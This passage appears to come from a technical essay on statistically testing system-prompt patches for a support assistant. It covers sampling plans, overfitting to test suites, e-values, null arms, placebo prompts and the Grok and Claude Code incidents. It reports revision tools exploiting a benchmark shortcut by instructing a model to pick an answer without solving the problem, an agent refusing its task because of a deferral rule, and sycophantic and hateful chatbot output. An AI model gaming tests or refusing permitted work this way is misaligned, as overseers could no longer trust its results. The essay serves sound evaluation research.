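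Buyers of lots also have a remedy that the company lacks. Under one common scheme, the buyer inspects every item in a rejected lot and replaces the defective ones. NIST gives the average defect rate that remains after this sorting as

P(accept) · p · (N − n)/N,

where N is the size of the lot. For very large lots and a (300, 0) plan, this average can never exceed 0.12%, whatever the quality of the goods that arrive. Very bad lots rarely get through without a full inspection, and the good ones have few defects to begin with. The company cannot sort tomorrow's conversations and replace the bad ones. If it rejects the patch, it still has an assistant that makes false promises.

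The two kinds of risk and the operating characteristic curve also apply to testing a prompt fix, provided the company meets certain conditions. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of the standard, assumes that failures occur at random and independently of one another. The company's 30 complaints in ten wordings each don't meet that assumption. The company must also keep the prompt and the model unchanged during the test.

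Factory inspection also separates the maker from the inspector. A supplier who fails an inspection has to make a new lot, and the inspector draws a new sample from it. A team that patches a prompt usually does both jobs. It sees which tests failed, edits the prompt and runs the tests again.

### Editing until the suite passes

Suppose that every time the patch fails, the team rewrites it and draws 300 fresh conversations. Suppose also that none of the rewrites helps, and the true rate stays at 1%. Each attempt has a 4.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

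1 − (1 − 0.049)^10 = 40%.

After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one inadequate fix has passed by luck is about one half. The final report would show 300 passes out of 300, and a reader who didn't know about the earlier attempts would take that as strong evidence.

Allowing one retry under the (300, 0) plan raises the consumer's risk from 4.9% to 9.6%. Retrying is tempting because the plan rejects so many good patches that a team that believes in its patch has some reason to blame bad luck. A team that wants to give good patches a better chance should choose a plan like (775, 3) at the start.

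Military inspectors became stricter after repeated failures. Under the rules in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, they moved a supplier to tightened inspection when two of five consecutive batches failed, and returned it to normal inspection only after five consecutive batches had passed. They discontinued inspection if the supplier stayed on tightened inspection for five consecutive batches. ISO (2026) says one aim of its scheme is to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep quality up.

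The company can apply the same principle by dividing its 5% risk among the attempts. If it plans for ten, it can allow each a risk of 0.5%, which requires 528 passes with no failures. It can also leave the number of attempts open by allowing 2.5% for the first and halving the risk for each later attempt. The total then stays below 5% however many attempts it makes. The first attempt needs 368 passes with no failures, the second 437 and the third 505, so each rejection adds about 69 tests to the next attempt.

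The calculation above assumes fresh conversations for each attempt. Teams more often rerun the same suite, and then it no longer applies. In the extreme case, the team could write the correct reply to each of its 30 complaints into the system prompt. The assistant would probably pass all 300 tests while still making false promises in 4% of real conversations. The binomial formula puts the chance of such a pass at about five in a million, but it applies only to tests that did not influence the prompt.

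Teams seldom copy test answers into the prompt, but adding an instruction after each failure also tends to fit the prompt to the tested cases. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers said they had changed rules to correct an AI tool's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. *TextReg* (2026) describes how prompts grow longer and collect narrow instructions when automatic tools revise them this way, so performance improves on the examples used for tuning but the gap between those examples and other kinds of task widens. For example, the line "do not promise a refund for a duplicate hotel charge" may fix one complaint and have no effect on any other.

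### What happens on tests the prompt has never met

The usual protection is a held-out set, which consists of tests that the team sets aside before it begins and does not look at while writing the patch. Automatic prompt optimisers provide evidence on how much difference a held-out set makes, because they edit and retest prompts quickly and record every step.

Some improvements carry over quite well to held-out examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 prompts edited by an optimiser gained an average of 7.9 percentage points in accuracy on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on held-out examples. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gain shrank only from 2.9 points to 2.6, while on the other benchmarks it shrank from 15.0 points to 8.9. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on only 24 tasks raised the score on 500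 held-out tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, although none of the held-out tasks shared a topic with the tuning tasks. The gain on the 24 tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to choosing the best of several prompts with a small sample and a noisy grader.

Results on small tuning sets can also mislead badly. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 held-out examples differed by more than 8 points. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that the optimiser GEPA had revised using 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. A team that looked only at the final prompt's results on its own examples could have released a prompt much worse than the one it started with.

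Researchers have studied the same problem in harnesses, which are the prompts, tools and code around a model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided 89 command-line tasks into 45 for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average success rate on the final tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness.

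Wang and colleagues interpret this as a strong tendency to overfit, meaning to suit the tuning tasks at the expense of others. Their results can also support a milder interpretation, because revising and testing a harness on the same tasks raised the single-attempt success rate only from 67.6% to 69.7%. There was therefore little gain that could fail to carry over to other tasks. A small real improvement would also be hard to detect with 34 tasks.

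Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked directly at where the gains came from. They compared each revised harness with two variants. One was the original harness with as much computing as the revised version used, for example by taking a majority vote over ten answers. The other was the revised harness with any detected shortcuts removed. If S is the score on the tuning tasks, the total gain splits into three parts:

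- overfitting = S(revised) − S(revised without shortcuts)
- extra computing = S(original with more computing) − S(original)
- remainder = S(revised without shortcuts) − S(original with more computing)

In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. The overfitting share is a minimum because the audit may have missed some shortcuts, so real improvement accounted for at most the remaining 32%.

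A shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, shows how this could happen with a system prompt. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option stating this was the right answer every time. Three revision tools found the pattern. One wrote a program to find the option, one made it the default choice in a written guide, and one added an instruction to select it without solving the problem. The last two changed only the text the model reads, as a behavioural patch does.

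### A held-out set can share the suite's flaws

The same option also appeared in 53 of LiveMath's held-out questions. With its revised harness, the smallest model that Ding and colleagues tested answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the 71 questions without the option. Its overall held-out score had improved, although its mathematical ability had hardly changed.

The company would have a similar problem if it split the 300 tests from its folder of complaints in half at random. Most scenarios would have wordings in both halves, and a prompt line written for one wording would probably also pass the test with the other. Splitting by scenario would fix that, much as the deep-research experiment separated its tasks by topic. But 15 held-out complaints would show only how the patch handles other complaints, so a claim about real use would still need a random sample.

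*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tests on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks as its training tasks, and also on five benchmarks that it did not use in the first stage of revision. The company could likewise add test conversations from another month or product line, but it would have to keep them separate from the random sample it uses to estimate the failure rate.

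A held-out set can help in choosing between candidate prompts, but it can't then also serve as the final test. Ding and colleagues used a separate validation set to pick the final harness in 16 settings. This raised the score on a third, untouched set in 10 settings and lowered it in 6, compared with picking the harness that did best on the tuning tasks. The company therefore needs one set for writing the patch, another if it wants to compare several candidates, and a sealed set for the final decision.

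### Using a sealed set more than once

Simulating and grading new conversations costs money, so a team whose patch fails the final test will want to reuse the sealed set. Whether it can do so depends on what it learned from the failure.

Suppose an independent tester holds 528 random conversations and tells the team only whether the patch passed all of them. The team stops at the first pass and makes at most ten attempts. Before each new attempt, it knows only that every earlier patch failed, so it would write the same tenth patch after any nine failures, whatever the conversations contain. The ten possible patches therefore don't depend on the tester's conversations. Each patch with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one such patch passes is at most 5%. The company can reuse the same 528 conversations for all ten attempts instead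 of drawing a new set each time, which would take 5,280.

This argument fails once the tester reveals more. If the team learns how many conversations went wrong, it can keep the edits that lower the count, including those that lowered it by luck. If the team reads the failed conversations, it can write instructions to fix those specific failures, and the sealed set becomes part of the ordinary suite.

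The limit also makes good patches more likely to be rejected. A patch with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass 528 tests without a failure only 35% of the time, and rerunning it on the same conversations would not give it a fully independent second chance. A larger sealed set with a few failures allowed would suit the company better.

Two methods from 2015 let an analyst learn more than pass or fail. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit many entries and see their scores on hidden data. It publishes a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants then cannot climb the table by collecting many tiny, lucky improvements. With k entries and n hidden examples, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of

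(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of examples affects the guarantee much more than the number of entries, which enters the formula only through its logarithm. Even thousands of entries therefore weaken the guarantee only to a limited extent. For ten entries and 300 tests, the formula gives 0.30, or 30 percentage points, before any constant factors. This guarantee may be useful in a contest with 100,000 hidden examples, but it cannot help the company decide whether a failure rate is below 1%.

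Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout for scientists who keep asking new questions of the same data. The scientist can explore a training set freely but can query the holdout set only through a program, which compares the two sets' answers to each question. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times. The noise keeps the scientist from learning about individual examples. With a few hundred tests, though, noise large enough to hide one conversation would also obscure the difference between 0.2% and 1%. For a suite of this size, a sealed set with a pass-or-fail answer is simpler and gives a more useful guarantee.

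### E-values and repeated looks

A team can also make repeated attempts with a single, unchanged patch by looking at the results and deciding whether to run more tests. Suppose it runs 299 tests and accepts the patch if none fail. Otherwise, it continues to a total of 473 tests and accepts if at most one has failed, then to 628 with at most two failures, and finally to 773 with at most three. Each of these rules has a consumer's risk of about 5% on its own, but a team that tries them in turn would accept a patch with a true failure rate of 1% about 10.7% of the time.

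E-values allow a team to look as often as it likes. An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the patch still fails at least 1% of the time. The calculation works like a series of bets against that hypothesis. The team starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, about 1.008, after each pass, and by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

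0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.002/0.01) = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1,

so the bets are fair and the team expects to gain nothing. If the true rate is higher, it loses on average. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a stake will ever reach 20 to 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every test, stop when it wants and accept the patch if the stake has reached 20, with a consumer's risk of at most 5%.

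The stake is the reciprocal of Wald's ratio. It reaches 20 after 373 passes with no failures, and each failure adds 200 to the number of passes needed. A patch with a true failure rate of 0.2% reaches 20 after about 620 tests on average.

The original rule of 299 clean tests also fits this scheme, as a bet that the patch never fails. Each pass multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, and a failure multiplies it by zero. The stake exceeds 20 at the 299th clean test, but a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. The slower bet takes 74 more tests in the best case, but it lets the team recover from a failure without breaking the rules.

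E-values solve the problem of repeated looks at one patch, but if the team tries ten patches and accepts the first to reach 20, its risk again approaches 40%. To offset this, it would have to raise the target to 200, which takes 659 passes with no failures. E-values also don't make it valid to test a patch on the suite the team used to write it, because the multipliers are fair only for new conversations.

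### How EvalRx verifies a repair

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards in an open-source system that uses AI agents to diagnose and repair other models. A repair can be a prompt rewrite, a change to the surrounding software or, with a person's approval, further training.

EvalRx first divides the test cases into an exploration set and a sealed confirmation set. Its agents search the exploration cases for patterns in the failures. They write down a hypothesis about the cause and commit to a test that would support or refute it before running that test. Because the agents may examine dozens of patterns, EvalRx corrects for the number of comparisons, using e-values in some analyses. The agents then try several repairs on the exploration cases, starting with the least invasive kind. They freeze the best repair and its success rule, then compare the model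 with and without the repair on the same sealed cases.

The system adopts a repair only if all four of these conditions hold:

- the evidence supports the diagnosis
- Δ_target > δ_min
- R_non-target ≤ ρ_max
- tier ≤ L_max

Δ_target is the improvement in the behaviour that needed fixing, and δ_min is the smallest improvement that counts. R_non-target measures how much other behaviour got worse, and ρ_max is the most that is tolerated. The tier is the type of repair, and L_max is the most invasive type allowed. After adopting a repair, the system must use fresh cases for the next round. It also keeps the original model for comparison, so that a series of small losses cannot go unnoticed.

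In one test, the model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B was poor at sorting words. The agents found that it repeated words and copied them inaccurately, so they added a prompt instruction to copy strictly. Accuracy on the held-out cases rose from 12.0% to 25.6%, with 22 cases fixed and five broken. EvalRx counts this as a verified repair, although the model still gets about three quarters of the cases wrong. In a test of audio understanding, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 60.2%, but the evidence supported none of the proposed causes, so Liu and colleagues report an improvement with an unexplained mechanism.

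They acknowledge some gaps in their experiments. They had too few examples to set aside a separate group for choosing between repairs. They used the exploration cases instead, which may favour repairs tailored to those cases. The sealed comparison should catch a repair that works only on those cases, but it cannot recover a better candidate that the agents discarded. The experiments also adopted at most one repair for each combination of model and task, so they do not show whether gains would accumulate over many rounds.

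A refund patch that only halved the rate of false promises could pass all four of EvalRx's conditions and still exceed the owner's limit. The company could check both requirements by running the old and new prompts on the same sealed sample of 775 random conversations. The old prompt should fail about 31 of them, and the owner would accept the new one only if it failed no more than three.

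## Telling the patch's effect from chance

Comparing the two prompts matters even more when the tests come from old complaints. The assistant failed in all 30 of the company's scenarios because each was chosen for a failure. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give less extreme results when measured again. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make a useless patch look effective.

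### Old failures often pass when run again

Suppose every billing conversation carries the same 4% risk of a false promise. If the team picks one conversation that produced a false promise and reruns it with the old prompt, the rerun has a 96% chance of passing, because that conversation was no riskier than the others. If the team reruns all 30 complaints once this way, there is a 29% chance that all 30 will pass, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

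Suppose that 4% of conversations produce a false promise every time and the rest never do. Every logged failure then comes from that 4%, and would fail on every rerun if nothing had changed. A pass would therefore be evidence that something had changed.

Real systems probably lie somewhere in between. As before, let P(x) be the share of conversations of kind x, q(x) the chance that the assistant fails in one, and p the overall failure probability. Kinds that fail often supply more of the log, so conversations of kind x make up a share P(x) · q(x) / p of the logged failures. Each of them fails again with probability q(x). The chance that a logged failure fails again is therefore

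Σ P(x) · q(x)² / p = p + Var(q)/p,

where Var(q) is the variance of q across conversations. If every conversation carries the same risk, the variance is zero and the formula gives p, or 4%. If each conversation fails either always or never, the variance is p(1 − p) and the formula gives 1.

The company's assistant fails in 1% of routine conversations and 31% of conversations about disputed charges. Disputes make up a tenth of conversations but 77.5% of logged failures, so a logged failure will fail again when rerun with probability 0.775 × 31% + 0.225 × 1%, or about 24%. If the company added a line to the system prompt that had no effect, the other 76% would still pass, and the line would appear to have fixed them.

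At that rate, the unpatched assistant would fail about 73 of the 300 tests, so regression to the mean alone can't explain a run with no failures. But the calculation assumes that each test recreates the original conversation. If the test script leaves out whatever triggered the failure, such as an earlier message or a slow billing system, the old prompt might pass nearly every test too.

### A fresh run of the old prompt

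The remedy is a null arm, in which the team reruns the unpatched assistant on the tests after choosing them. The team then uses that rerun as the baseline instead of the original failures.

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) did this for the support assistant of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers for researchers. The assistant answers users from passages it finds in the facility's documentation. It often asked a follow-up question when those passages already contained the answer, so the team tested a change to the prompt used for 99.5% of its traffic.

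The experiment used 288 questions from real use, which were kept fixed along with the passages the search had returned. Two models each answered every question twice with the old prompt and once with the new one. The second old-prompt run bypassed the cache of earlier replies, because the server could otherwise have returned the same replies again and made the assistant look perfectly consistent.

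| Replies to 288 questions | Old prompt | Old prompt, run again | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 answered when it should have asked | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 asked a clarifying question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 answered when it should have asked | 15 | 17 | 24 |

Claude Opus 4.8 asked 44 fewer clarifying questions with the patch, but it also asked 17 fewer in the null arm, where the researchers reran the old prompt. Without the null arm, they would have credited the patch with a drop of 44 instead of 27. For GPT-5.6, the null arm only changed the estimated drop from 32 to 31. A team can't know in advance how much a null arm will change its estimate.

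Individual replies varied far more than the totals. In these experiments, an unchanged system altered about a quarter of its responses. In one run, 27 of 188 results changed but the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points, so about 15 changed in one direction and 12 in the other. A developer who read only the improved replies would have found a dozen or more apparent fixes in a system that hadn't changed.

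The patch also made some responses worse. The counts of clarifying questions include necessary ones, and with the new prompt both models more often answered a question that didn't say which computer the user meant, without asking. Jiang and colleagues estimate about four good changes for every bad one, and say experts should weigh the trade-off before anyone deploys the patch.

### Comparing the same tests in pairs

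Because both prompts face the same questions, the team can compare the results question by question. Suppose b tests fail with the old prompt and pass with the new one, and c tests do the reverse. Tests with the same result under both prompts don't help to show which is better. If the new line has no effect, each of the b + c differences is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the chance that this many coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the results did:

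p-value = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c, and the result can't exceed 1.

For GPT-5.6, the number of replies that should have been questions rose from 17 to 24, with a p-value of 0.039. Those figures fit only one split, in which eight cases got worse and one got better (2 × (1 + 9)/2^9 = 0.039). Chance alone would rarely produce such a split. The rise from four to nine for Claude Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence, because even if all the changes went the same way, five differences give a p-value of 2/2^5, or 0.06.

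Pairing, which tests both arms on the same questions, makes a real effect easier to detect because differences in question difficulty don't obscure it. GPT-5.6's clarifying questions fell from 68 to 37, which gives a p-value below 1 in 100,000 in McNemar's test. If the two arms had used separate sets of 288 questions, the same counts would have given a p-value of about 1 in 1,200.

Under this formula, even a perfect patch can't reach the usual 5% significance threshold unless the old prompt fails at least six of the company's 300 tests. If the old prompt fails five and the new one fails none, the p-value is again 0.06. With six failures, it falls to 0.03.

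McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the company's ten wordings of the same complaint may not be. Suppose the old prompt fails 12 tests and the new one fails none. Counting these as 12 separate improvements gives a p-value of 0.0005. If all 12 failures come from three complaints, the evidence is closer to three improvements, which give a p-value of 0.25. The team could avoid the problem by scoring each complaint once, according to whether its ten wordings failed more or less often with the new prompt.

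The original complaints can't replace the null arm. Suppose the team pairs each logged failure with one rerun under a useless new line, and 29 of the 30 reruns pass. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 1 in 268 million. The result is meaningless because the test assumes that, by chance, a failure is as likely to become a pass as a pass is to become a failure, but every complaint started as a failure and couldn't get worse.

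A comparison also needs enough failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4% to 2% in random conversations, the company would need about 1,140 conversations with each prompt. This figure treats the two groups as separate, but pairing saves little unless both prompts tend to fail in the same conversations. Testing on the old complaints is more efficient. If the unpatched assistant fails in 24% of them, about 160 independent tests with each prompt would give the same chance of detecting a patch that halves the rate.

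Paired results can also show what replaced the failures. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), models answered questions from a user who held a false belief, with and without an instruction against sycophancy. The instruction reduced shifts from correct to incorrect answers by up to 6.5 percentage points in some settings. But with step-by-step reasoning turned off, DeepSeek shifted from correct to uncertain answers at a rate of 21.8% and Doubao at 20.9%, which a score that counted only wrong answers would have missed.

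The team should also alternate between the two prompts during the same hours, so that any update by the provider affects both.

### A placebo for prompts

A null arm controls for random variation, but it can't show that the new line works because of its content. Adding any line makes the prompt longer and changes the text from which the model computes every later word. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of editing the prompt, because replies to the control questions also changed under the new prompt. They write that separating the two would require a placebo prompt.

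A placebo edit is a line that has nothing to do with the failure but is similar to the patch in length and form and goes in the same place. The company's patch might read "Do not promise a refund unless the billing system has approved it." A placebo, also twelve words long, could be "Write the month as a word unless the customer has used numbers." If false promises fall by about the same amount with either line, the instruction about refunds is probably not the cause.

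Jiang and colleagues did use this kind of control in another experiment. The assistant knew little about AI coding tools, so they added a documentation page about the tools to the model's input. A score for how well the replies used the relevant facts rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same size, the score was 0.060. The improvement therefore came from the page's content, not from the extra text.

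Other experiments have found that length or format can matter more than content. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) examined why a model became less accurate after reading several proposed solutions to a problem. Solutions to unrelated problems, in a prompt of similar length, caused much of the same loss. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that studies of how examples in a prompt change a model's internal activity should always include random text of the same length. Without that control, researchers may get the direction of a relationship wrong.

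Evidence on rules for coding agents also gives some reason for doubt. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected. Only explicit prohibitions helped on their own. The company's line is a prohibition, which is mildly encouraging, but those experiments measured performance on coding tasks, so the result may not carry over.

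No placebo text is certain to be inert. In the experiment with unrelated solutions, 104 of the model's 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems, so the placebo had introduced errors. A placebo can also be too similar to the real patch. If the company used "Do not promise a delivery date unless the warehouse has confirmed it" as its placebo, the assistant might become more careful about promises in general, including refunds. The team could then wrongly conclude that the refund line added nothing.

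*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small code-writing models, offers a useful control, which keeps the prompt's planned structure and removes or mismatches only the content relevant to the task. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control to test a reminder against seeing false patterns. It replaces the reminder with a placeholder of about the same length, an instruction to consider both groups and format the answer clearly. Both the reminder and the placeholder changed some of the model's internal activity, but only the reminder substantially increased activity linked to analytical and causal reasoning.

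An owner who only wants fewer false promises may not need a placebo. If the new prompt beats the null arm and meets the 1% limit, it is worth using whatever the reason for the improvement. The reason matters more when the team wants to copy the line into another product, or when someone later proposes to shorten it.

### Adding a line and taking it out

A team can test whether a patch in a long prompt still matters by removing it and rerunning the tests, which researchers call an ablation. An ablation can give a very different estimate of the patch's effect than testing the prompt before and after adding it.

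Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant that uses a Claude model to help people prepare for severe weather. The prompt includes a sentence instructing the model, on days without official alerts, to say plainly that there are none and not to invent urgency. Fadurudeen ran 32 cases with no active alert, each with and without that sentence, once in a sparse neutral prompt and once in the full production prompt. A false alarm was any reported severity above "none".

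| False alarms in 32 cases | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 28 (87.5%) | 10 (31.3%) |
| Full production prompt | 1 (3.1%) | 0 |

In the neutral prompt, the sentence prevented 18 false alarms and caused none, which chance can't plausibly explain. Regression to the mean isn't a concern either, because Fadurudeen hadn't chosen the cases for having failed. But the test had no placebo sentence, so some of the effect could come from adding any instruction to such a sparse prompt.

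Removing the sentence from the production prompt brought back just one false alarm. Fadurudeen concludes that the sentence can prevent many of the false alarms on its own but isn't necessary when the rest of the prompt is present. Something else in the production prompt, or in the format it requires for answers, also prevents false alarms, and the study doesn't identify what. Someone who tested the sentence only by removing it might therefore wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

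The sentence may even be equally effective in both prompts. In the neutral prompt, it cut false alarms from 28 to 10, or 36% of their former number. The production prompt was expected to produce only one false alarm without the sentence. The same effect would reduce that to about a third of a false alarm, which is consistent with seeing none.

A single false alarm in 32 cases does not show that removing the sentence is safe, because the exact 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate without it is about 14%. A team that wanted to delete the sentence would need many more quiet days in its tests.

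How much the sentence matters also depends on what counts as a failure. The model rated 27 of the 28 false alarms under the neutral prompt as "minor". If only ratings of "moderate" or higher count, the neutral prompt produced one false alarm in 32 cases, which left little for the sentence to fix.

A team that tests its prompt by removing one line at a time can therefore mistake useful lines for useless ones. Suppose the company's prompt already has a line telling the assistant to pass refund requests to the billing team, and either that line or the new one alone might prevent most false promises. Removing just one of them changes little, so the team may conclude that neither is needed. If it then deletes both, the false promises return.

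Testing all four combinations of two lines would reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra line. A prompt with ten lines has 1,024 combinations, while removing one line at a time requires 11 versions, including the original. A practical compromise is to delete one line, keep it out, and test the remaining lines again before deleting another. The team can then test every combination of just the few lines that deal with the same behaviour.

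### An instruction that only seemed to work

Fadurudeen also tested a prompt fix for the opposite failure. The assistant had no access to official alerts and sometimes described conditions as calm while a warning was in force. The proposed fix instructed the assistant to tell users it couldn't see live alerts and to direct them to official sources.

In a pilot with 16 cases, the model gave no false reassurance with this instruction, which looked like a complete fix. In the final study of 69 cases, it gave false reassurance in 31 with the instruction and 26 without it. In the paired comparison, 14 cases got worse and 9 got better (p = 0.40). The instruction led 12 replies to disclose the missing information, but it didn't reduce false reassurance.

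The pilot's small size, which Fadurudeen blames for the misleading result, can't be the whole explanation. If the true failure rate was near 45%, the chance of seeing no failures in 16 cases was less than 1 in 10,000. The data and the grading method also changed between the pilot and the final analysis, and those changes probably mattered more.

The grading method alone could make the instruction look effective. An automatic phrase search measured a false reassurance rate of 21.7% without the instruction and 5.8% with it, but the search missed 53 of the 57 failures that Fadurudeen found by reading the replies. A new instruction can change the assistant's wording so that a phrase search no longer detects the failure.

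Fadurudeen read the replies in random order with the name of each condition hidden, which makes it harder for a grader to favour the patch. This protection was only partial, because a reply that mentioned a particular warning could be recognised as coming from a model that had seen the alerts. Fadurudeen was also the only grader, had built the assistant, and wrote the final categories after a first round of results. The company could hide the prompt version in the same way, but should use a grader who didn't write the patch.

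### What three runs can show

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* replays five past mistakes that AI agents made in one person's collection of documents and scripts. For each mistake, the researcher made one copy of the project as it stood just before the fix and another with only that fix added. Both copies had the same neutral description in their change history, so the agent couldn't tell which was which. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

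| Past failure | Kind of fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had been reversed | Prompt rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a risky command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
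| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Prompt rule | No result | No result |

Three of the five failures didn't occur with or without the patch. The study suggests that newer models may avoid these mistakes on their own, or that the reconstructed tasks may have left out whatever triggered them. Regression to the mean could also explain the result, since all five cases were chosen for having gone wrong before.

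Only one of those three cases tested a prompt rule. The researcher left the written ban on the dash in both copies and removed only the automatic check. No run tried to use the risky command, so the block on it never triggered.

A frozen test also has to fix the date. The last case gave no result because the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, which made old deadlines in the project look urgent. Another rule then required it to put off nonessential work, and it declined the task in all six runs. The same rule accounts for the missing run in the first row.

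An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did carry out the estimation task. Its estimates were at least twice the real time in two of three runs without the written rule and in two of three with it. The two failures with the rule don't prove that it has no effect. If a rule cut the failure rate from 80% to 40%, three runs with it would still have a 25% chance of producing at least as many failures as three runs without it.

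Three clean runs are weak evidence too. With no failures in three runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. The zeros in the table could therefore come from a fix that makes a large difference or from one that still leaves the failure happening half the time.

The clearest result, three failures in three runs without the fix against none in two with it, has a p-value of 0.10. Three failures can fall among five runs in ten ways, and only one puts them all in the runs without the fix. If the missing third run with the fix had also passed, the one-sided p-value, which counts only differences in the fix's favour, would have been 0.05, the lowest that three runs per condition can give. There is also direct evidence of how this fix worked, because the automatic check blocked the commit and listed the lines with the wrong counts. A line in a system prompt leaves no such record, so testers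 can detect its effect only by comparing failure counts.

More runs would have been cheap. The 30 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Running each condition 30 times instead of three would have cost about $35, and no failures in 30 runs would have lowered the upper bound on the failure rate from 63% to 9.5%.

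## What a patch breaks elsewhere

Counting false promises before and after a patch doesn't measure how the patch affects the assistant's other work. The company's new line is about refunds, but it is also in the prompt when a customer wants to change a card or download an invoice. In ordinary software, a programmer can make a rule run only when someone asks for a refund, but a line in a system prompt is part of the input for every token the model writes, so it shifts the probabilities in every conversation. Starting the line with "If the customer asks for a refund" doesn't prevent this, because the condition is itself more text for the model to interpret.

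Most of these shifts are probably too small to matter, but a line about refund promises could also make the assistant reluctant to promise a callback. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar side effect in their supercomputing assistant, which asked fewer needless questions after the patch but also skipped some necessary ones.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, someone had already caused trouble by changing its system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who pointed out that editing a prompt changes a chatbot's output extremely quickly, without accounting for the rest of the system.

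On the night of 7 July, an xAI update to code that feeds into Grok accidentally restored a set of deprecated instructions. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI later apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

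To find the cause, xAI ran ablations on the instructions and identified three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. A reviewer could easily have read all three as harmless notes on style, since none contains an instruction to produce hateful content. The line about tone resembles ChatGPT's "match the user's vibe" instruction, which OpenAI removed but which turned out not to have caused the sycophancy. Reading a line therefore seems to be a poor way to predict its effects.

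xAI had also changed Grok's prompt on purpose at about the same time. The new text told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July. Anyone who knew only about that change might have blamed it for the whole episode. The attribution to the three older lines rests on xAI's own experiments.

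xAI deleted the deprecated code and published the new prompt, but the episode caused a further problem in a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought about something, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI adjusted the prompt again, and Willison (2025) picks out an added line that begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". That line, too, is present for every question that users ask.

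### Claude Code in April 2026

Grok's replies were so bad that xAI noticed them the next morning. Smaller damage can go undetected through weeks of testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

A few weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic began adapting Claude Code to it. The model was wordy, which made it better at hard problems, but Anthropic tried to shorten its output through training, product design and the system prompt. One new line in the prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or edits a file, and limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Staff tested the change for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

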